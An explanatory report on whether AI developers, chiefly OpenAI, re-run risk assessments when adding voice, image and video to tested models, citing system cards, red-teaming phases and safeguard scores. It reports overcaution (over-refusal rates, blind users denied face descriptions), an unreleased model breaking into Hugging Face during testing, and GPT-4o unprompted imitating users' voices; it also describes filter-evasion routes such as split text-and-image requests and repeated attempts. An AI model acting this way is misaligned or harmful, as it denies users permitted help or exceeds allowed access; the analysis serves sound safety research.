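# Adding voice, images and video to an assessed AI model: when is a new risk assessment needed?

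## What modalities are and how AI models are assessed

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Before releasing a new model, the leading developers test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Many models later gain the ability to take in or produce speech and images. The earlier test results may no longer apply to such a model, and developers have made different decisions about whether to repeat the tests.

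A modality is a form in which a model takes in or produces information, such as text, audio, images or video. A model's input and output modalities can differ. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video, and produces text, audio and images but not video. The risks depend on whether a model takes in a modality or produces it. For example, someone might identify a stranger with a model that analyses photographs, or create a fake photograph with a model that generates images.

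### Pipelines and native modalities

A developer can add voice to a text model without changing the model. ChatGPT's original Voice Mode did this with a pipeline of three models: one transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 read the transcript and wrote a reply, and a third turned the reply into speech. OpenAI's launch post *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) reports that users waited an average of 2.8 seconds for an answer with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Because GPT-4 received and produced only text, it could not detect tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and it could not laugh or sing in reply.

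GPT-4o replaced the chain with a single network trained on text, images and audio together. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. A modality is called native when the same network handles both it and text.

Some designs fall in between. *DeepOmni* (2025), a paper on speech models, describes systems in which the language model passes its internal states to a separate speech decoder. The decoder predicts speech tokens (small units of sound, like the word fragments a text model uses), and another component turns the tokens into a waveform. In a fully native design, the language model produces the speech tokens itself.

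This difference matters for risk assessment because every request and reply in a pipeline passes through a text stage. The language model therefore works under nearly the same conditions in which its developer tested it, and text filters can check all requests and replies. The new risks come mostly from the added parts, such as a synthetic voice that resembles a real person's. A native voice model does not need a text stage. OpenAI transcribed GPT-4o's audio to run its existing text filter on it, but a transcript leaves out the tone of voice, which the model might be responding to.

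It is less clear how much native models use tone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with pipelines and found that the speech models hold acoustic information internally but leave most of it unused. Pipelines did about as well as leading speech models when the recording was clean and the transcript contained everything the task required. If the same is true of commercial products, a text assessment reveals more about a native voice model than the model's architecture would suggest. However, some of the tests used synthetic speech, which has less natural rhythm and intonation than spontaneous speech and may have inflated some of the measured effects.

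Recent products combine these designs. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), it passes questions that need a web search or deeper reasoning to another model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps talking while it waits. OpenAI calls GPT-4o's image generation native, meaning that the ability is part of the model, but inside ChatGPT the chat model still invokes it as a tool and can decline to do so.

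### The staggered release of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o's modalities in stages, starting on 13 May 2024 with text and image input and text output. It held back the rest. OpenAI said that audio presented "a variety of novel risks" and that it needed weeks or months for infrastructure, safety work and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves). The launch post already included a scorecard of severe risks, dated 8 May.

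OpenAI had planned to start a small trial of Advanced Voice Mode in late June, but on 25 June it announced that it needed another month to reach its "bar to launch", as Digital Trends reported. The trial began on 30 July with a small group of paying users, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out 'Advanced Voice Mode' to ChatGPT Plus Users* (2024). The full system card is dated 8 August, nine days after the trial began. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode rolling out right now* reproduced OpenAI's 24 September announcement that everyone on the Plus and Team plans would have the feature within the week. Video input followed in December, according to an OpenAI newsletter, *Advanced Voice Mode gets video* (2024).

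Image output was released last. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) dates the release to 25 March 2025, more than ten months after the text release. By the end of June 2024, however, outside testers had already worked with a version of GPT-4o that produced images.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which severe risks it tests for, when it tests, and what it does with the results. The second version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A faked intimate photograph or a cloned voice on the telephone can ruin someone's life but falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles such harms under other policies.

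A framework's risk categories are the kinds of severe harm it covers. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of AI to speed up AI research. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The list OpenAI used to assess GPT-4o in 2024 included persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it in 2025, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm. This change matters for assessing modalities because persuasion is the category that a human-sounding voice would most obviously affect.

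Within each category, the framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 gave. This extra help is called uplift. "Critical" means a qualitatively new kind of threat, and it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and in September 2026 its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

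The main concern when a modality is added depends on the model's existing risk ratings. GPT-4o scored Low in cyberattack and biology, so the concern was that voice or images might raise it to a higher rating. If a model is already rated High, a new modality may not change the rating, and safeguard transfer matters more. This is the degree to which refusals and filters built for text still work on speech or images.

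The process starts with a trigger, an event that requires the developer to assess a model, such as the release of a new frontier model or a large enough change to an existing one. OpenAI then runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies. It makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects.

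In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing much of its safety framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. A separate OpenAI (2026) document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

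The public mostly learns about assessments from system cards, or model cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. When a product changes, the developer may publish a new card, an addendum to the old one, or nothing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed separate cards for an image product, ChatGPT Images 2.6, and a voice model, GPT-Live-1.1.

### Two kinds of test

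System cards report two kinds of result that are easy to confuse. One comes from dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help cause severe harm if it did not refuse. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used 172 tasks from Capture the Flag hacking contests, where contestants search for a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The model had a standard set of security tools and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of the high-school-level tasks, none at college level and 1% at professional level. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk Low.

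Refusals would spoil such a measurement, so developers try to remove them. In its biology study, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version it had trained to answer risky questions directly.

A content and misuse test checks, with the safeguards on, whether the released product produces output its policies forbid or can be used for everyday abuse. Before releasing GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI had outside testers try to extract forbidden pictures, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and ran the system on it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that, with filters on prompts and finished images, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and passed the check for needless refusals 94.1% of the time. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the first rate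 to 97.1% but lowered the second to 85.6%.

Neither result can replace the other. A model that knows enough virology to be dangerous may pass every content test because its filters are good, and a model that knows no virology may still produce fake nudes on request. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities mainly in text, and persuasion was the only category it also tested in audio. Many of its new content tests, however, dealt with voice.

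### Why a new modality raises a question

Neural networks store what they have learned in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a developer switches on a modality that a network already had, the weights may not change. Digital Trends described Advanced Voice Mode as essentially a new way to interact with the same GPT-4o, which would mean there is nothing new to test.

But users can now give the model new kinds of input and get new kinds of output. Someone whose bacterial culture has gone wrong may not know which features to describe, but with image input they can send a photograph. OpenAI found that GPT-4o could sometimes interpret contamination in bacterial growth from a picture, though it made frequent errors on complicated figures. OpenAI also warned that without safety controls the image generator could provide schematics and instructions for making weapons. Under the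 framework, any one-time test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out. Only testing can show whether a new modality is one of those ways, and the answer could well differ between biology and hacking.

The phrase "the same weights" is also only roughly accurate. OpenAI planned further post-training before releasing GPT-4o's audio, so the model behind the voice product was probably not identical to the one users had been typing to since May.

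How much a developer can rely on an earlier assessment depends on what it has done since. The case for relying on the old results is strongest when the developer switches on a modality in a model that has already been assessed, as with GPT-4o's voice and image output. A developer may instead derive a new model from an assessed one, for example by training it further on speech or training a smaller model to imitate it. The new model has different weights, and if the developer relies on the earlier model's results, it is using an inherited assessment. GPT-Live is close to this case but does not quite fit, because it hands work to GPT-5.5 during the conversation.

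A standalone image or video generator, such as OpenAI's Sora, which turns text into video, has no assessed text model whose risk assessment could carry over to it. It is unclear whether a framework about weapons, hacking and self-improvement applies to such systems at all. In its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI reasoned that image models cannot write and run code, so it saw no evidence of meaningful risk in cyberattack or self-improvement. It did not extend this reasoning to biology.

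There are three views on what a developer should do when adding a modality to an assessed model. The first is that the original assessment still applies, because the model's knowledge and reasoning have not changed. The second is that the new modality needs its own content and misuse tests, because it allows abuses that text did not. The third and most demanding is that developers must also repeat the dangerous-capability tests in the new modality, because a diagram or spoken walk-through might help someone whom written text did not help.

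A company can act on more than one of these, even within a single release. In March 2025 OpenAI ran thousands of content tests on GPT-4o's image generator and stated in a footnote that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations". In April 2026 it asked a bioweapons expert to judge pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0, learned that a few were accurate enough to potentially help a novice, and applied safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company built new content tests from real and synthetic speech for GPT-Live in July 2026, but for biology and cyberattack it relied largely on the safeguards of the models to which GPT-Live delegates.

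## The view that the original assessment still covers the model

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both released models with new modalities while relying mainly on dangerous-capability tests of an earlier or related model. Their safety documents each justify this in a sentence or two. Pieced together from these documents, the full argument is roughly that a model is dangerous because of what it knows and how well it reasons, both of which depend on its weights. Text is the best channel for getting that knowledge out, so the model's results in text set an upper bound on the help it can give through speech or pictures. The severe harms in a safety framework, such as an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, do not depend on whether the instructions came as a paragraph or a diagram. On this view, a model that passed its tests in text needs no new ones when a modality is added.

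Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for an image generator based on the language model Gemini 3 Flash, uses a version of this argument. Google had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable model at the time, which reached none of the company's capability thresholds. Google's assessments suggested that the image generator would perform similarly, so the company was confident that it would not reach them either. The card does not describe those assessments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), published three months earlier, gives only the result for the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, and leaves readers to assume that it also applies to the image generator.

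Google uses similar reasoning when no modality changes. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, it relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results for Gemini 3 Flash because Flash is the less capable of the two. Relying on earlier results can save a lot of work. For example, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people to measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, and questioned them again a week later. A developer that can predict the result of such a test could spend that effort on testing stronger models.

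### Knowledge in the weights

The claim about weights fits GPT-4o well because its modalities are built into the model itself. OpenAI wrote in its launch post for image generation that the feature lets the model "link its knowledge between text and images". If image generation uses the same knowledge as chat, turning it on gives the model no new knowledge of biology or chemistry.

But a written test may miss some of the capabilities in the weights. OpenAI also wrote that its models had learned how images relate to each other as well as to language. A network trained this way might be able to draw a correctly assembled piece of equipment that it would describe badly in words. Someone testing it with written questions would then underestimate it.

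The weights may also have changed since OpenAI assessed them. In its launch post, OpenAI credits "aggressive post-training" for some of the model's visual fluency, but does not say whether this happened before or after the 2024 tests. The extra training probably taught the model to draw well and follow instructions, and is unlikely to have added much dangerous knowledge. But that is a guess about a changed model, and it is weaker evidence than tests of the released weights would be.

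Newer products fit the claim less well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a thinking mode that searches the web while it prepares a picture, so some of what ends up in the picture was never in the weights. (By then, April 2026, OpenAI was testing its pictures for biological risk.)

### Text as an upper bound

People probably get the most help from a model through text, because it can hold long procedures and exact quantities, and they can search it, copy it and run it as code. Google listed small text, long paragraphs and factual accuracy as weaknesses of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and all three matter for a laboratory protocol. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice, it left out or rewrote tasks involving equations and code because it found them awkward to turn into audio.

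There is little direct evidence for this view. Only OpenAI's persuasion tests covered both text and speech. OpenAI rated text just inside Medium and voice Low. These ratings seem to support the view, but they do not show that voice was less persuasive than text, because the two studies measured different things. The text study compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers and measured opinions on political topics. The voice study compared the model with human speakers and measured which party people said they would prefer.

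OpenAI gave the voice model general-knowledge quizzes, but used them to compare its performance across different users' voices, not to compare speech with typing. It also ran 22 evaluations of medical knowledge, all in text. OpenAI wrote that refusals had carried over from text to audio, but that future work would have to test whether the medical results did too.

The upper-bound argument is also wrong to treat pictures and text as alternatives, because people who use an image generator inside ChatGPT have both. They can read the written instructions and then ask for a diagram of the step they did not understand. Text with pictures is at least as useful as text alone, since people can always ignore the pictures, so the relevant question is how much the pictures add.

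Call the uplift from text *T*, the extra uplift from pictures *D*, and the level at which a model counts as High *H*. The upper-bound argument amounts to saying that *D* is zero, which is hard to believe and also more than the developer needs. The model stays below the threshold as long as

*T* + *D* < *H*

A rough estimate of *D* is enough if *T* is far below *H*, but not if *T* is just below *H*, because even a small *D* could then take the model over the threshold. *T* is also uncertain, since any test gives only a lower bound on it.

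In March 2025 the gap for GPT-4o was probably large. OpenAI had rated it Low in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy (the ability to act and acquire resources without human help). Under the rules then in force, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), Low in biology was two levels below High and meant the model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. OpenAI had stronger models than GPT-4o by then, but in the April 2025 version of the framework it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

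For GPT-4o to become dangerous in those areas, then, pictures would have had to help people more than all the progress in OpenAI's text models since its release. This seems very unlikely, which is a better reason for skipping the tests than the claim that text is an upper bound. The reason was temporary, though, because OpenAI wrote in the same passage that its systems would "soon" be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm.

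### Whether severe harm depends on the format

Whether a new assessment is needed depends on the risk category. For cyberattacks, the format hardly matters, or text is more useful, because an attacker needs code that runs and would have to retype code shown in a picture. The same is true of autonomy, which OpenAI tested with tasks such as setting up a language model on a rented server.

Biology is harder to judge. A recipe is mostly words and quantities, but people following it also have to handle equipment and recognise when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o covered every stage from the idea for a weapon to its release, but participants only answered questions, so the study could not have shown whether a drawing helps someone doing laboratory work.

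The claim is wrong for persuasion, at least as OpenAI defined the category at the time. The 2023 framework covered the power of both "static and interactive model-generated content" to change what people believe or do, and gave a polished podcast as an example of strong persuasion. In 2024 OpenAI ran a separate persuasion study for voice, so it had accepted that the format could matter. It also opened its launch post for image generation by observing that people have always used pictures to persuade.

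Persuasion was still one of the framework's four categories when OpenAI launched image generation on 25 March 2025. OpenAI had tested articles, chatbots, audio clips and spoken conversations, but its published results included no test of persuasion with generated pictures. The new generator could make photorealistic images of real politicians, which OpenAI had tried to prevent in its earlier DALL·E image models. The decision to launch is still defensible, because GPT-4o was only borderline Medium for persuasion and High required the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent". Fake photographs were also easy to make with other tools. But neither point follows from the text results, and OpenAI made neither in the addendum. A few weeks later, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, as its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.

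### The March 2025 footnote

OpenAI addressed the question in a one-sentence footnote to the addendum it published with the image generator. It wrote that, under its framework, the launch triggered no Preparedness evaluations "beyond those originally conducted for GPT-4o", but gave no reasons. The 2023 framework required tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective computing power more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It did not mention new modalities. OpenAI must have decided that generating images was at most a trivial change in each of the four categories.

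The main text of the addendum seems to contradict this. There, OpenAI described the generator as significantly more capable than its predecessors, listed instructional diagrams among its new abilities, and warned about weapons schematics.

The two statements are compatible because they have different subjects. In the warning, OpenAI compares the generator with earlier image models such as DALL·E 3, which were bad at text and diagrams. The footnote is about GPT-4o as a whole, which could already write instructions. An ability can be new for an image generator without making the whole model more dangerous, but OpenAI did not publish evidence that this was true of weapons diagrams. A dangerous-capability test would have measured what the warning describes, which is what the model can do without its safety controls.

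What OpenAI did test was the controls. It had several layers of them:

- The chat model could refuse to start the image generator.
- If it did start it, classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and could stop the request.
- Once the picture was finished, further classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies checked it before the user saw it.
- Users who OpenAI believed were under 18 faced stricter limits.

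OpenAI ran these layers on synthetic conversations and prompts that reflected real use, as well as on the outside testers' conversations. It scored how well the system avoided forbidden output ("not unsafe") and needless refusals ("not over-refused"), with 1 as a perfect score.

| Test set | Filters only: not unsafe | Filters only: not over-refused | With chat refusals: not unsafe | With chat refusals: not over-refused |
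|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, all topics | 0.955 | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic, all topics | 0.969 | 0.899 | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-world prompts | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.932 | 0.993 |
| Illicit instructions, outside testers (25 examples) | 0.999 | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.959 |
| Illicit instructions, synthetic (309 examples) | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.948 |

The rows on illicit instructions are the closest OpenAI came to testing its own warning. They cover violent crime and theft as well as weapons, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for weapons. The human-made set has only 25 examples, compared with 364 for erotic content and 1,266 for violent, abusive or hateful images. Its score of 0.999 is odd, because a single failure in 25 would bring a simple pass rate down to 0.96. OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the figure.

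The synthetic set is larger, and about 2.3% of its results were still unsafe with every layer switched on. That rate may be acceptable for everyday abuse, but it is less reassuring for rare, severe harm, because a determined person can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, someone who tried 30 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one forbidden picture (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). Real failures probably cluster around particular kinds of request, and many of the forbidden pictures would be of little use to anyone planning a catastrophe. But filter scores don't measure how useful the pictures that get through would be. OpenAI tested the generator's raw capabilities internally before the outside testers started, to decide what they should focus on, but the addendum includes no results from that work.

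Two writers who read the addendum closely did not discuss the footnote. In *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he normally checks system cards for catastrophic risks, but since this was "an image model", he argued against excessive censorship instead. He admitted that he had not thought seriously about pictures that contain harmful true information, and agreed that OpenAI should stop people from using pictures to get what the chat model would refuse to write, but still called images "a non-catastrophic area". The software developer Simon Willison found the launch's most interesting details in the system card update, and picked out the sections on public figures and bias. Both seem to have regarded an image generator mainly as a source of offensive or deceptive pictures, and OpenAI may have seen it the same way.

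### GPT-Live and the argument from delegation

OpenAI gave a fuller justification for its voice model GPT-Live in July 2026. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the launch and concluded that neither GPT-Live-1 nor the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini could plausibly count as High in any category "when operating without delegation" to a stronger model. OpenAI then went through the categories one by one in the system card.

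GPT-Live can call on OpenAI's flagship models for biology and chemistry, and those models' own safeguards cover the work they do. OpenAI also added automated monitors that can interrupt or end a call if the conversation becomes potentially harmful. The flagship models' safeguards also cover delegated cybersecurity work, and the voice models cannot run code and have little access to tools. OpenAI promised to reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. It did not run its self-improvement tests because the voice models had scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence.

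This is a better argument than the 2025 footnote because it does not depend on text being the best channel. A model that cannot run code has limited hacking ability in any modality, and a voice model that is generally weaker than one OpenAI has already assessed is unlikely to be better at AI research because it can talk. OpenAI also gave reasons that outsiders can check and named a change that would make it reconsider. Its task was easier than in 2025, though, because persuasion was no longer a category and a voice reading out instructions adds less to text than a diagram might.

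However, the comparison with GPT-5.5 Thinking is reassuring only if that model was itself below High in self-improvement, and the GPT-Live card does not give its rating. OpenAI also did not state in the card whether it ran biology or cybersecurity tests on the voice models or judged those categories from the models' general ability.

The larger difficulty is that the group rated the voice models without delegation, while users get them with it. For the complete product, OpenAI relies on safeguard transfer, which means the stronger model has to recognise a dangerous request when it comes from a voice model instead of a person typing. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the two models run separately but share the context of the conversation, which should help because the stronger model can see what led up to a request. But the voice model decides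 which requests to hand over and which to answer itself, so someone could get part of a dangerous answer from each. The monitors on the call might catch this. OpenAI's published results for GPT-Live cover the product with delegation, but they come from content tests, which do not measure how much the two models together could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

The stronger model will also change. OpenAI designed GPT-Live to "continuously use the latest models and agents", so the voice product can become much more capable without any change to the voice model. Each new partner model should come with its own assessment and safeguards. However, OpenAI's promise to reassess covers new tools and cybersecurity, not a more powerful partner model or a new kind of input such as video.

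## The view that a new modality needs its own content and misuse tests

Once a model can hear and speak, it can cause new kinds of harm even if it is no better at designing weapons. It might imitate someone's voice, recognise a stranger from a recording, or guess a caller's religion from the way they talk. These harms fall far below what OpenAI's safety framework counts as severe, so dangerous-capability tests are not designed to detect them. The text model's content tests would not detect them either, because a text model does not take in or produce audio.

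A developer also has to consider whether harms it has guarded against in text could recur in the new modality. For example, it has trained its text model to refuse requests for help with a crime and built filters to detect dangerous text. If these safeguards work just as well on speech and pictures, the developer only has to test for new harms. Otherwise, it also has to repeat its text content tests in the new modality.

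A developer can accept this view and still rely on earlier dangerous-capability results, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it released GPT-4's ability to analyse pictures.

### The 2023 precedent for vision

OpenAI gave a few partners early access to GPT-4's image input in March 2023 and released it widely in September. The company's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says that models which handle images as well as text "expand the risk surface", and describes the tests OpenAI built for images.

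Many of them concerned people in photographs. OpenAI tested whether the model would name celebrities, members of Congress and private individuals, using pictures of its own employees for the last group. After safety training, the model refused more than 98% of these requests. It also refused every test request to infer something the picture could not support, such as a woman's job. OpenAI measured two other abilities that a text model lacks. One was identifying a photograph's location, which the model could generally do only to the level of a city. The other was solving CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

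To check whether its safeguards for text also worked for images, OpenAI converted its existing text tests into tests with images. After further training on examples that mixed text and pictures, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI also added software that reads any text in an uploaded image and passes it to the text filter. Together, the software and the model's own refusals met the company's target of refusing 100% of a set of forbidden text requests presented as images.

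A harder problem is a request whose text and image are harmless separately but harmful together. A filter that checks each one on its own will miss it. OpenAI named this as one of the model's new risks and directed some of its extra training at such requests.

OpenAI did not repeat its tests for severe risks. It wrote in a footnote that GPT-4 with vision "inherits the assessment" of GPT-4 for weapons and self-replication, because "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". This is more of a reason than OpenAI gave for image output in March 2025, but OpenAI published no measurements to support it. The outside testers' findings are consistent with the footnote. The model could take in complex diagrams from scientific papers, but it also merged neighbouring labels, overlooked symbols and misidentified drugs from pictures of their chemical structure. Such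 mistakes made the 2023 model a poor laboratory assistant, but they would not justify the same footnote for a model that reads diagrams well.

OpenAI learned of a drawback to the new refusals from Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people. By September 2023, its trial of GPT-4 with vision had 16,000 users, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met and relatives in family photographs. Sighted people get this information by looking. OpenAI said it was designing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped one day to let blind users identify people too. A refusal rate of 98% shows that the model follows the rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good for everyone who uses the product.

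### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI did much more for voice. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. In this kind of testing, called red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave, including in ways its developer has not thought of. OpenAI divided the work into four phases, each with a more finished version of the model.

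| Phase | Testers | What the model took in | What it produced | Form of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Real time, in the iPhone app |

The testers looked for new risks and then tried to defeat the safeguards as OpenAI built them. OpenAI turned some of their conversations into automated tests that it could rerun on later versions. The work continued for more than a month after the text release in May and probably contributed to the delay OpenAI announced on 25 June. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant feature to address safety issues*, the company explained that it was "improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain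 content".

On rare occasions the model began speaking in a voice like the user's without being asked to, which would have been hard to predict from text. OpenAI published a recording in which the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. The company linked some of these incidents to very short, often inaudible messages, for example when the user coughed or was driving with the phone in hands-free mode.

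OpenAI responded by training the model to speak only in preset voices, which it had created with actors, and by building a separate classifier that checks the voice while the model is talking. If the voice does not match the chosen preset, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends. The same safeguards stop people from deliberately using ChatGPT to impersonate someone, which was the more obvious danger because a cloned voice is useful for fraud.

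OpenAI reported that in its internal tests the classifier caught 100% of meaningful deviations, and that 96% of its alarms in English and 95% in other languages were correct. That share could be much lower in daily use, because real imitations are rare and false alarms can happen in any conversation. The red teaming showed that the classifier's performance varied between languages, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was cutting off more non-English conversations than it needed to.

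Other tests covered what the model might infer from a voice. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse to identify speakers by their voices, but to answer if the words identified the speaker, as a famous quotation would. An early version refused correctly in 83% of cases, and the released version in 98%. Correct answers to the permitted questions rose from 70% to 83%.

OpenAI also distinguished between traits that nobody can hear and traits that a listener might hear. The model had to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence or religion, but could say that someone seemed to have a British accent. It responded correctly in 60% of cases at first and in 84% after training.

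The early version's scores are good evidence for testing each modality separately. Without training aimed at voices, the model failed to refuse about one in six requests to identify a speaker and got four in ten questions about traits wrong. OpenAI could fix much of this, but only after measuring it.

OpenAI's tests did not cover some harms. OpenAI blocked erotic and violent speech by running its text filter on a transcript of the user's request, and noted that it had not designed this to cover sounds without words, such as screams or gunshots. It also saw some early users talk to the model as if they had a bond with it, including one who said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought a human-sounding voice might make people more attached to the model and planned to study this, but had no score for it in 2024. It concluded that voice did not meaningfully increase severe risks.

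### What OpenAI tested for live video

On 12 December 2024, OpenAI began letting paying users share live video from their phone cameras during a voice conversation and share their screens. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finally launches screen and live video observation for paying ChatGPT users* (2024), Google had launched similar features in Gemini 2.0 the day before.

The GPT-4o card shows that OpenAI had tested video to some extent. In the last phase of red teaming, 65 people used the iPhone app to test a version of the model that accepted both audio and video. Across all four phases, the testers' topics included identifying people and working out locations, which are both relevant to camera input. OpenAI also evaluated the model's vision and found no risks beyond those in its cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4 with vision.

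However, the card gives no score for video on any test. All its new measurements of safe behaviour concern voice, and it does not mention screen sharing, which can expose other people's messages and documents. The testers finished more than five months before the launch. The web version of the card contains nothing about the December release, so if OpenAI ran further tests in the meantime, it did not add them there.

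The 2023 tests on still images cover part of the gap, since a model that refuses to name a stranger in a photograph may well refuse when the stranger walks past a camera. But live video allows more than a single photograph does. In *OpenAI: Voice mode FAQ*, Willison described introducing ChatGPT to his chickens by name over live video, after which it could tell him which was which later in the same conversation. Doing this with people would come close to judging whether two pictures show the same person, which OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with vision to refuse. A content test could show whether GPT-4o refused to do it over live video.

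OpenAI relied partly on warnings. In a test version of the app, Android Authority found a warning to users not to rely on the camera for live navigation or for decisions that might affect their health or safety. The year before, Be My Eyes had told its blind users not to use the tool to cross the street or read prescriptions.

According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, OpenAI will retire Advanced Voice Mode on 11 December 2026. This older mode is the only version of ChatGPT's voice feature that supports live video and screen sharing. Its replacement, GPT-Live, supports neither. If OpenAI later adds video to GPT-Live, it will be adding a modality that its published tests of GPT-Live did not cover.

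### How far GPT-4o's text safeguards carried over to speech

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's text safeguards also worked for speech by converting the prompts from its existing text tests into audio with its own voice generator, then grading transcripts of the model's replies. It concluded that the refusals it had trained into the text model had carried over.

OpenAI published two different sets of scores for how well the model avoids unsafe output. The main text of the PDF version of the card gives 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio. The appendix gives 0.99 and 1.0, and the web version uses these higher figures throughout. OpenAI did not explain the difference. Both sets support its conclusion, because the text and audio scores are never more than 0.02 apart. The model was also about equally likely to refuse harmless requests in the two modalities. In the appendix, audio did at least as well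 as text in all six of the most serious categories, including violent and non-violent crime.

These results are good evidence about whether the model still refuses a forbidden request when a clear synthetic voice reads it out. They are weaker evidence about conversations with real people. OpenAI noted that synthetic prompts might not capture things such as unusual intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. It had also seen anecdotal evidence that the model became less safe with poor recordings, noise and echoes, and when someone interrupted it. There is no figure for this effect to compare with the 0.93, but these conditions are normal in a kitchen or a car.

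Accents seem to have mattered less. OpenAI tried 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in how the model followed its safety rules. It used its voice generator for these tests too, and did not test other languages.

Grading a transcript is reasonable when the harm comes from the words, as with instructions for a crime, but it doesn't work for harms that depend on how the model speaks. A reply that sounds seductive or contemptuous may seem harmless in a transcript. OpenAI graded the audio itself only where it had to, as in the tests for voice imitation.

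### GPT-Live's tests and the older voice mode

OpenAI built two new sets of tests for GPT-Live in 2026, using lessons from two years of Advanced Voice Mode. For the first set, it took real conversations from users who had agreed to share their recordings, and removed personal information. For the second, it wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. OpenAI compared the new models with the older ones on both sets. A score of 1 means the model always responded safely.

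| Category | Real prompts: older voice mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: older voice mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
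| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
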